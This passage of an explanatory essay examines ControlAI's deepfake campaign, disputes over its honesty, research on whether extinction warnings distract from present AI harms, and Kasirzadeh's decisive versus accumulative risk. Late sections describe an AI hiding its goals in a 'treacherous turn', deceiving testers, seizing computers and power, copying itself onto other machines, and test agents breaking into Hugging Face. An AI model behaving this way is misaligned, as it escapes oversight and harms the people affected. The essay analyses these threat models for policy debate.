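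Alfour does not explain the remark about funding. He may mean the early campaigns helped attract donors, or that the group could not yet afford anything longer. If the early campaigns did attract donors, the deepfake campaign may have helped in the way its defenders expect, by building an organisation that could later campaign on extinction. But Alfour reports only that the money came afterwards. The other two campaigns were about the most powerful models, and donors worried about extinction may have cared more about those campaigns.

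Miotti and colleagues call the deepfake campaign "a sincere effort". They are proud of what it achieved and still think deepfakes need legislation, but they decided to focus entirely on extinction. They consider the deepfake campaign a worse use of time than their current one, though they see no need to apologise for it.

### The dispute over honesty

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Alfour's essay appeared, thought the deepfake campaign had been misleading. In the comments he accused ControlAI of presenting deepfakes as a much bigger problem than they are, with cherry-picked statistics and no real arguments. He also guessed that the group had acted in bad faith. He wrote that he would be surprised if its leaders thought deepfakes were so terrible, and that he suspected they mostly wanted to slow down AI. He added that, without the risk of extinction, substantial regulation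 of AI because of deepfakes would obviously not be worth it.

Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He quoted its web page, which warned that a deepfake can steal a person's face, voice and identity, and that one photo or ten seconds of speech is enough to make one. He said the page was for the general public, and that readers who wanted fuller arguments could find them in the group's policy report. He asked how serious Habryka thought the campaign had made deepfakes look, and which passages had given him that impression.

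#### Were the claims true?

The claims that Alfour quoted are broadly accurate. Habryka was wrong that the campaign made no arguments, since Miotti and Wasil had written a policy paper. He had a better case about the statistics on the growth of deepfakes and fraud, which could make the evidence seem more precise than it was. However, those statistics do not show that ControlAI knew it was exaggerating.

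Campaigns about extinction can mislead too. During ControlAI's campaign against responsible scaling policies, a critic objected to a banner on its social media account that quoted Dario Amodei as saying there was a one-in-four chance that AI causes human extinction. Amodei had said that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation might be between 10 and 25%. The banner used only the top of his range and referred to extinction specifically rather than catastrophe in general.

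In April 2026 ControlAI had a similar problem with one of its own numbers. It first titled its fundraising appeal *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. Readers objected that the title made a guess look like a calculation, since the authors had written in a footnote that they produced their probabilities "mostly by gut feeling". The authors changed the title, and one of them explained that two of them had guessed separately and both had come close to 10%.

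#### Did ControlAI disclose its motive?

Habryka had no direct evidence for his suspicion and called it a guess. Someone could also have both motives, wanting to protect women from sexual deepfakes and hoping that developer liability will slow down dangerous AI. Miotti and Wasil hinted at this kind of second purpose in their policy paper, but ControlAI's material for legislators left it out.

Alfour wrote that many people think it dishonest to believe in extinction risk, work at an AI policy organisation and not make that belief abundantly clear. He also thought that if staff at the UK's AI Security Institute cared mainly about extinction, it was bad that the institute's report on AI trends did not mention it. By Alfour's own standard, ControlAI's public deepfake material was at fault for not mentioning extinction, even if every claim in it was true. Alfour partly concedes this when he says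 that the group knows the Spectre from the inside, but he does not say that the deepfake campaign should have mentioned extinction.

In a later exchange, somebody accused ControlAI's leaders of consistent deception and of deliberately conflating extinction with other risks. Miotti replied that the group had talked about extinction for years and had been among the first to do so regularly in mainstream media. He cited his 2023 *Time* article, Leahy's address to the House of Lords that September and a debate at the Cambridge Union in October. He also pointed to the group's homepage and to the more than 130 lawmakers who now supported campaigns that explicitly mention the risk. He complained that Habryka had made vague accusations for years, and asked for links to whatever the group had done wrong.

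Miotti's list makes it hard to believe that ControlAI hid its fear of extinction, which anyone who looked up its leaders could have discovered. But his dated examples, which are only a selection, jump from October 2023 to October 2024, and the deepfake campaign took place between those dates. They show what the group said elsewhere, but not that it mentioned extinction to the legislators whose support it wanted on deepfakes. Since 2025 this problem has largely disappeared, because the statement that lawmakers now sign begins with extinction.

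#### Would the policy make sense without extinction risk?

Habryka offered to explain why deepfakes alone could not justify substantial regulation of AI. Alfour invited him to do so, but said he had probably spent more time on the question than Habryka had. He also argued that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent and regard stopping it as a moral priority. These attitudes do not show that deepfakes justify substantial regulation, because a particular law against something abhorrent can still do more harm than good.

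The answer probably differs across the parts of ControlAI's proposal. Punishing people who make sexual deepfakes places almost no burden on developers. Requiring cloud companies to check their customers, or developers to keep image models behind an online interface, would affect many people who never make a deepfake. A government would have to weigh the burden on those people against the abuse and fraud the rules would prevent. Neither Habryka nor Alfour tried to estimate either.

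Women's organisations and the actors' union wanted developer liability for reasons unrelated to extinction, so people could sincerely support it for the sake of present victims. They may have misjudged its drawbacks, but ControlAI did not need to deceive them into supporting it. The campaigners' motive matters more for rules that would mainly help control future AI. A legislator who supported such a rule because of deepfakes would have accepted its drawbacks without hearing the main reason for it.

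## The view that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

AI ethics critics think a campaign about extinction, such as ControlAI's current one, can do harm even if everyone behind it is sincere. They usually call such warnings a "distraction", which can mean that the warnings use up the limited attention of lawmakers and the public, direct money to the wrong work, benefit AI companies, or replace concern for real victims with concern for imagined ones. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Researchers have mostly tested the claim about attention.

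### Limited attention

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument at the end of March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training giant AI systems. In a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic. They had proposed the same thing in 2021. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations and that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. Among these harms they listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the concentration of power and a surge in synthetic media.

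Gebru and her colleagues had accused the institute of ignoring synthetic media, which include deepfakes, eleven months before it took up the problem in the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. They also wanted companies that build generative systems to be held responsible for what those systems produce, which is close to supply-chain liability. The two sides disagreed much less about the remedy for deepfakes than about why deepfakes mattered.

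Four AI researchers explained in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how this distraction might work. People and institutions can attend to only a few things at once, and they take cues from one another about what to focus on. A warning repeated by many famous scientists can therefore draw in regulators, the public and other researchers at the same time, leaving them less time to address mass surveillance, disinformation or the military misuse of AI.

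Alex Hanna and Emily Bender thought warnings of extinction had already drawn attention from present harms in Washington. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, they described a summer 2023 meeting at which AI executives made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Hanna and Bender complained that the "toothless" commitments hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography.

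*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical issues that leading international governance initiatives discuss. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. However, the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

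A gap of this kind does not by itself prove distraction. Governments may neglect biased algorithms because the remedies are expensive or because the people affected have little power, and they could have neglected the problem just as much if nobody had mentioned extinction. The critics' claim depends on what governments would have done without the warnings, which is much harder to establish than what governments discussed.

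### Money

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has set out the argument about money in the most detail. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to superintelligence as the sole focus. It reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for work on the safety of superhuman AI, and the British and Canadian governments' AI safety institutes back an international fund with a similar purpose.

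Donors can also pay for access to politicians. In 2022, an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with US senator Martin Heinrich, who was one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Loi and colleagues call this direct institutional influence. The fellowship gave Katz access to an important senator, but they do not identify anything that Heinrich did differently as a result.

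The $336 million has a similar weakness as evidence. A donor who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have spent it on preventing pandemics, in which case groups working on algorithmic bias would still have received none of it. To show crowding out, the critics would need to find a donor or government that moved money from work on AI's present harms to work on extinction. Such a shift is more plausible at a ministry with a fixed research budget than at a foundation that exists largely because its funders worry about catastrophe.

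### What the companies gain

The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages investment in AI firms and weakens the case for regulating them, because each country wants to build the machine before its rivals do. It also complained that a small group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion of risk to the exclusion of others.

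Loi and colleagues add that fear of extinction costs a company nothing, because the company keeps its profits if people can control superintelligence and has no use for them if people can't. The company can also point to its safety research when somebody asks about its energy use or about chatbots that manipulate users. *What Is AI Safety?* warns that if "safety" came to mean only the prevention of future catastrophes, developers could talk about it constantly and still resist effective rules, and governments would leave experts on present harms out of the discussion.

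In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), most of them academic philosophers, reconstruct this reasoning from press articles and examine it step by step. The argument starts with the premise that talk about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The next step is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

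Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the warnings. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. AI executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and others with no AI company to protect. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in rebutting the claim that such warnings distract from present harms, though readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

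The argument about company interest is strongest against the companies' own warnings, especially when they come with voluntary promises. ControlAI made much the same complaint about responsible scaling policies in 2023. The argument is weaker against a campaign to ban superintelligence, because a company would lose a great deal if a government believed the warning and passed a binding law that stopped it from training its next model.

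### Imagined and real victims

Gebru and her colleagues wanted policymakers to think about people such as immigrants who face automated border controls, women forced to wear particular clothes, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. DAIR wanted these people to have a say in decisions about AI, and did not trust technology leaders, or academics who depended on the industry's money, to speak for them.

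Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter made a similar point in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, and added the environment to the list of what AI already harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to the global South, arguing that rich countries are trying to reduce future suffering while remaining ignorant of existing suffering elsewhere, such as the effects of online misinformation in Kenya.

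Loi and colleagues think some advocates neglect present victims because of the way they calculate. The longtermism they criticise holds that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, because so many people might live then. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average the project saves a million lives, more than a law against deepfakes could save. An advocate can use the same calculation against almost any present concern, and it leaves out a person's right not to suffer abuse.

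Not everyone who fears extinction bases their argument on future generations. About eight billion people are alive today, and many AI safety advocates expect superintelligence within their lifetimes. The same one-in-a-million project would save 8,000 of them on average, and good laws on present harms might do as much good. If the project instead lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would save 80 million. So the comparison depends heavily on the probability of extinction and on whether anybody can reduce it.

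In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticises the *Nature* editorial for ignoring a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard, with about one serious accident per ten million flights. The editors would have to be extremely confident to dismiss a risk to the whole species on that standard, and Price doubts they had the expertise to justify that confidence.

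Loi and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody has a real probability to use in such a comparison. People can measure the probability of a coin landing heads by tossing it many times, but estimates of the risk of extinction from AI come from experts' opinions. Price accepts that the estimates are rough but says this is normal for new risks. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated one in about 100. The thousandfold difference supports both sides a little, since the numbers were unreliable but the engineers were right to worry.

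Price's rule justifies looking into extinction risk, but it does not settle how much attention the risk should get, and it does not justify taking attention from women who are victims of deepfakes. Price wants people to work on both problems and calls the quarrel between the two sides an unnecessary distraction.

### Five indicators from 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, noticed that people were asserting or denying, without checking, that warnings of extinction distracted from present harms. He looked for signs that these harms had lost attention or money since the spring, when the public letters brought extinction into the news. He said he was closer to the safety side than the ethics side.

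Grunewald started with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference, workers' rights and several other present harms. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence that concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms, but gave it less weight than the executive order because an international meeting naturally concentrates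 on global dangers.

Grunewald then examined Google searches since January 2022 for fourteen topics, including present harms, well-known AI ethics critics and their organisations. Searches for eleven of the topics rose after extinction became prominent. But ChatGPT had also increased interest in AI generally, so he built a simple statistical model to separate this from interest in extinction. For ten topics, the model showed no clear effect. More interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and with fewer for copyright. Grunewald mentioned copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion, although his table also shows a small drop for "AI ethics". The model assumes that no hidden cause affects several of these searches at once. He admitted that this was unrealistic and called the result weak evidence.

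On Twitter, AI ethics critics gained followers at least as fast during the publicity about extinction as before it. Meredith Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, each gained many followers at about that time. Some of those people may have followed them for their arguments about extinction, such as Whittaker's attacks on the "ghost story", without becoming more interested in present harms such as biased hiring software.

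Grants to AI ethics organisations also increased. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. Grunewald warned that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the figures are evidence only against an immediate collapse in funding.

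His last indicator was a comparison with environmental issues. Air pollution contributes to about one in ten deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets more attention in international politics. He found no sign that climate change had made rich countries forget about air pollution, and exposure to air pollution had fallen in those countries. But exposure might have fallen faster without climate change on the agenda, so he did not think the comparison settled much.

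The same problem affects most of Grunewald's evidence. Nearly everything connected with AI was growing in 2023, so grants to AI ethics groups could have risen and still been smaller than they would have been without the warnings. He concluded only that there was some reason to think the warnings had not yet reduced attention or money for present harms. He also came to think the question unimportant, because people who agreed on how likely extinction was would soon agree on how much attention it deserved.

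### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention more directly in three online experiments in 2024. They report the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political views.

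One group of participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

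Everyone then rated what AI might do. In the first experiment, participants answered a single question about how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might answer this in different ways, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all of these measures. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

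| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
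| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four could fall below 0.05 by luck, so they adjusted the P values to make the test stricter.

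As expected, the headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen. Most of the ratings rose slightly, though only the increase in February was statistically clear.

The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less. After adjustment, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment found no such fall. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among the Americans who took part. But half the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June experiment could not have detected a fall that occurred only in Britain.

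In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps they gave any serious harm a high score, in which case the impact question is too crude to show much about their priorities.

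Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, though their paper's title is more confident. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems, and Gilardi said that public debate should not treat the two as alternatives. The experiments support Hoes's cautious wording. Reading a few stories about extinction does not generally make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs.

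### Newsrooms, parliaments and funders

A survey experiment measures opinions, and people can raise one rating without lowering another. But space on a newspaper's front page, time in a committee's schedule and money in a foundation's budget are limited. A committee that spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on deepfakes too, even if every member rates both as extremely important. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single reading, whereas the critics worry about the effects of years of coverage. Ratings do not show whether people would act on their concerns, which Trippenbach and colleagues tried to measure separately.

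Researchers chose the headlines in the experiments, so the results don't show whether editors run too many stories about doomsday, as the critics suspect. Counts of news coverage give some reason to doubt that they do. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that, across six world regions, existential risk's share of the coverage of AI risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. In one of the other regions, 50.9% of the coverage dealt with harms to society and 6.7% with existential risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasized tangible harms to society more than researchers did, and ranked deliberate misuse and misinformation higher.

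These counts make it hard to argue that warnings of extinction have pushed present harms out of the news altogether. But they do not show which stories editors dropped to make room for the warnings, or which stories ministers read. An interview with a Nobel laureate who fears the end of humanity may influence a government more than a dozen reports about copyright.

Politicians also respond to other politicians, officials and the stories people around them tell about the future. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) draws on the idea of "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of a technology's future that can shape what institutions discuss, fund and regulate. Price noted that by October 2023 extinction from AI had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament. This could happen without any change in ordinary readers' opinions. *Anthropomorphism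 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions about political agendas, funding and regulators.

### Do worries about AI reinforce one another?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and fears extinction himself, thought the experiments confirmed common sense. He argued that when people learn of a new danger from something, they usually become more afraid of it in general, rather than less afraid of its other dangers. From the published results, he thought headlines about existential risk had raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms had. For example, a parent who has just read that AI might escape human control may be more likely to believe that a chatbot could harm her child.

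Mowshowitz allowed for exceptions. Attention is sometimes scarce, particularly in politics, and if an advocate lists five dangers, opponents may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. A fixed budget for reducing harm also forces people to choose. But he thought that most measures against one kind of AI harm either help with the other or don't affect it.

Narayanan, one of the critics whose following Grunewald had tracked, said publicly after the experiments appeared that he had been wrong about distraction, having changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought distraction had affected neither people's opinions nor the coalitions that influence policy. He said the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one observer's opinion, but he is well informed and had previously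 believed the opposite.

Critics can accept all the experimental findings and keep much of their case. Hanna and Bender accused companies of using warnings and dubious research to misdirect regulators, which concerned them more than whether readers would stop caring about wrongful arrests. Loi and colleagues were concerned about who receives grants and who works in a senator's office. Hoes and Gilardi tested none of this. Their finding that the public worries more about immediate harms helps the critics a little, because it makes public demand a less likely explanation for the choice of subjects at Bletchley.

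The critics have not shown the opposite either. Their figures for spending on AI safety do not show that anyone else lost funding, and Grunewald's grants show that at least some of their own organisations were receiving more. Their claim about company influence is plausible for voluntary promises, but they would need to show that warnings of extinction helped companies defeat or weaken particular rules on present harms. Researchers could compare companies' lobbying on such rules when extinction was in the news and when it was not.

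### The effect of deepfake campaigns on concern about catastrophe

The experiments provide even less evidence about the opposite worry, that campaigns on present harms reduce concern about catastrophe. A person could come away from ControlAI's deepfake campaign more suspicious of AI companies and more willing to listen to warnings of extinction, or could conclude that the real danger of AI is fake pornography and that superintelligence is science fiction. Evidence that warnings of extinction don't reduce concern about deepfakes doesn't show which of these outcomes to expect, because campaigns on deepfakes could affect concern about extinction differently.

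One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed this out and gave a reason to expect a difference. People who want to stop the development of superintelligence because they believe it will kill everyone would also gain time to deal with bias and unemployment. Somebody who thinks bias is the main problem may accept companies building superintelligence as long as it isn't biased, and may attract money and talented people to that aim. Mowshowitz thought present-harms campaigns had already done damage in a different way. He wrote that officials in the Trump administration had come to hate the word "safety" because they associated it with AI ethics, and that this made it harder to get a hearing about extinction, though many of them would listen once somebody explained it. He offered no data for this claim.

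One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read only headlines about immediate dangers, and its members also rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi plot those ratings for June beside the control group's, but they don't estimate the difference or draw a conclusion from it. No later study appears to have tested whether reading about immediate dangers changes how people rate existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so another researcher could calculate the effect without running a new experiment.

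Even that calculation would cover headlines about immediate dangers in general, whereas ControlAI's campaign concerned one danger and asked for a law against it. A closer test would show some people the campaign's material, show others nothing, and ask both groups about catastrophic risk some weeks later. It would also need to include people who had signed a petition or written to their MP, since someone who has helped to win a deepfake law may feel that politicians have now dealt with AI.

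## The view that present and catastrophic harms share causes and remedies

Some researchers think present harms and catastrophic risk are connected, so nobody has to choose between addressing one and addressing the other. If the same careless decisions lead to both, or if enough present harms can add up to a catastrophe, then a good law on deepfakes also lowers catastrophic risk, even if it changes nobody's mind about superintelligence. Stix and Maas made a weaker claim when they recommended alliances between people who support the same policy for different reasons, since such alliances could succeed even if the harms were unrelated.

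### Four questions in place of two camps

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in 2019. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival. They distinguished immediate challenges, with "fairly clear players and parameters", from longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain. For example, a deepfake case has a known victim and a known kind of tool, while nobody knows who will build a superintelligence or how it will behave. They wanted people to study the connections between the two. Their distinction is compatible with this, since people can be sure about one effect of a technology and unsure about another.

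The Future of Life Institute (2018) had also denied that there was much of a trade-off, in a post published a year earlier, but for a different reason. It said that funding for both kinds of work was growing and came from sources that hardly overlapped. It also said that the work attracted different people, since someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms than superintelligence. If this was right, both fields could grow without harming each other, but it gives no reason to think that their subjects are connected. The post also predates 2023, when the two sides began competing for the attention of the same politicians.

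Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed replacing the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four questions, two about time, one about certainty and one about size. They thought people often choose a subject because of their answers about certainty and size. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for instance, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he doubted anyone could do productive work on it yet.

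Separating a system's abilities from the reach of its effects showed that researchers had neglected the long-term effects of existing AI systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked, for example, how products that rely on large amounts of data might change people's expectations of privacy. They placed most of their own research in this area.

A deepfake nude image harms a schoolgirl immediately, but deepfakes could also gradually erode trust in recordings, which could affect courts and elections for decades even if AI advanced no further. Prunkl and Whittlestone present these long-term effects as questions to investigate and do not claim to have shown that any of them would be catastrophic.

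### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University has described in more detail how present harms could lead to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to humanity's extinction or irreversible decline.

Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers to become more capable, then uses that capability to take over factories and power supplies. Each gain makes the next one easier and leaves people less able to intervene. Predators that eat too much of their prey go hungry and their numbers fall, but no similar limit would hold this system back.

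Accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until another event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a significant total. She draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. When one power station fails, for example, the extra load can make others fail too. In her account, many AI systems each damage a particular part of society, and the damage spreads from the economy to politics and back. As more parts weaken, society becomes less able to correct itself and can collapse from a shock it would once have absorbed.

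In Kasirzadeh's view, a harm that is not existentially serious in itself can still help cause an existential catastrophe. Many people on both sides of the dispute instead treat present harms and catastrophic risk as separate subjects. In a 2023 CNN interview, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that his fears were different from Timnit Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

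#### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. The distrust created by years of fakes deepens social divisions and makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

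Deepfakes make recovery harder in this story, but they do not cause the blackout or the crash. The story does not show how much harder they make it. A society with few deepfakes might recover from the same blackout, or it might collapse anyway because so many people had lost their jobs. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster even if people believed everything their governments told them, so a reader could reasonably conclude that protecting power grids matters more than banning deepfakes.

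Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more closely connected. She gives COVID-19 as an example of a crisis that began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse, since trade and ordinary life resumed.

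Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes her account more realistic than the paperclip story and is a reason to build better monitoring. But she leaves open how to set the thresholds a monitor would watch for, and says researchers still need to test her hypothesis with computer simulations. She sees no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive one. That may be fair, but legislators would still lack an estimate of how likely either one is.

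### Do they have the same cause?

Deepfakes and some possible catastrophes could both result from a company releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Developers of open image models let anyone download them and could not recall them when people used them to make fake nude images of classmates. A developer that released a much more capable model in the same way might help someone make a weapon. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which researchers at a pharmaceutical company examined whether drug-discovery software could also design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. In each case, the tool has legitimate uses and a person chooses to misuse it.

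A shared cause is much harder to find when the danger is that people lose control of an AI system. Häggström and others who fear this worry about the system's own goals. A filter that blocks nude images limits what a user can obtain, but it does not change what the system would do unprompted. Häggström also describes what Nick Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its real goals or abilities until it is strong enough to defeat people who oppose it. Such a system might refuse every request for a deepfake and pass its safety tests.

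A company might lose control of an AI agent before releasing it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A company could therefore keep every image model off the market and still lose control of an agent running on its own computers.

Deepfakes and a loss of control over AI might still share a more general cause, such as competition that makes companies rush. But almost every fault in an AI product would then have the same cause, and a law that dealt only with deepfakes would not change that competition.

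### Would the same rules prevent both?

A rule against sexual images does not necessarily restrain a system that acts on its own. A developer could obey the rule by removing nude pictures from its training data and blocking certain prompts. An AI agent that copies itself onto other companies' computers would not break the rule, because it makes no images.

Duties on developers are more useful, but how useful depends on what they require. The table gives a rough judgement of several proposed measures against deepfakes.

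| Measure | Sexual deepfakes and fraud | A person misusing a more advanced model | An AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for making deepfakes | Deter some people | No effect | No effect |
| Legal rights over one's face and voice | Let victims sue | No effect | No effect |
| Filters that block harmful requests | Prevent many fakes on services that companies control | Prevent some misuse | Little effect, since the system may act without a request |
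| Customer checks by cloud companies | Cut off some app makers | Could expose a suspicious customer | Could hinder a system that tries to rent computers, but not one on its developer's own machines |
| Tests before release | Find filters that are easy to get round | Find dangerous knowledge | Help if testers look for deception and begin before the company uses the model itself |

Only the last two measures would do much about a system acting on its own, and the tests would have to differ from those used for deepfakes. An auditor who checks whether a voice-cloning service obtains people's consent learns nothing about whether another model deceives its testers. A deepfake law could give the auditor the right to enter a company's offices, but the auditor would also need the skill and authority to examine models that make no deepfakes.

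*The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* (Ntow, 2025) proposes a stronger duty than most deepfake laws contain. Ntow, a master's student at the London School of Economics, objects that the EU AI Act treats deepfakes as a limited risk and relies largely on disclosure. She wants the Act to class AI used for deepfake fraud, impersonation or large-scale misinformation as high-risk, which would bring mandatory controls and audits. The rules for deepfakes would then be closer to those AI safety advocates want for advanced models. But the duty would still depend on what people use the system for, so a company training a dangerous model for some other purpose might escape it. Ntow also discusses Denmark's attempt to protect people's likeness through copyright law, which does not address an AI that pursues its own goals.

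Kasirzadeh herself expects her two routes to catastrophe to need different rules, so a government would need both sets. She recommends central control for decisive risk, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and plans for emergencies. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole financial system.

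This limits how far her argument supports deepfake laws. If she is right, a deepfake regulator could be a useful member of the network, warning others that impersonation fraud was spreading from banks to hospitals. It would not replace an agency with the power to stop the training of a superintelligence. ControlAI's main demand since 2025, an international ban on superintelligence, is a form of central control, unlike most of its deepfake proposals.

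Research can address both kinds of harm more easily than law can. Baum suggested in 2018 that people worried about near-term AI and those worried about long-term AI could both gain from technical research on making any AI more beneficial, and from encouraging AI researchers to care about how their work affects society. Kasirzadeh gives the example of interpretability. Researchers first wanted models whose decisions people could understand so that they could find unfair treatment, and others now study the inner workings of much larger models to detect dangerous behaviour. A reliable way to detect lies inside a model would help against both a dishonest chatbot and one trying to escape control. It would help less against deepfakes, because an image model usually makes just what its user requested, and the deception comes from the user.

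### Could deepfakes make a larger disaster easier?

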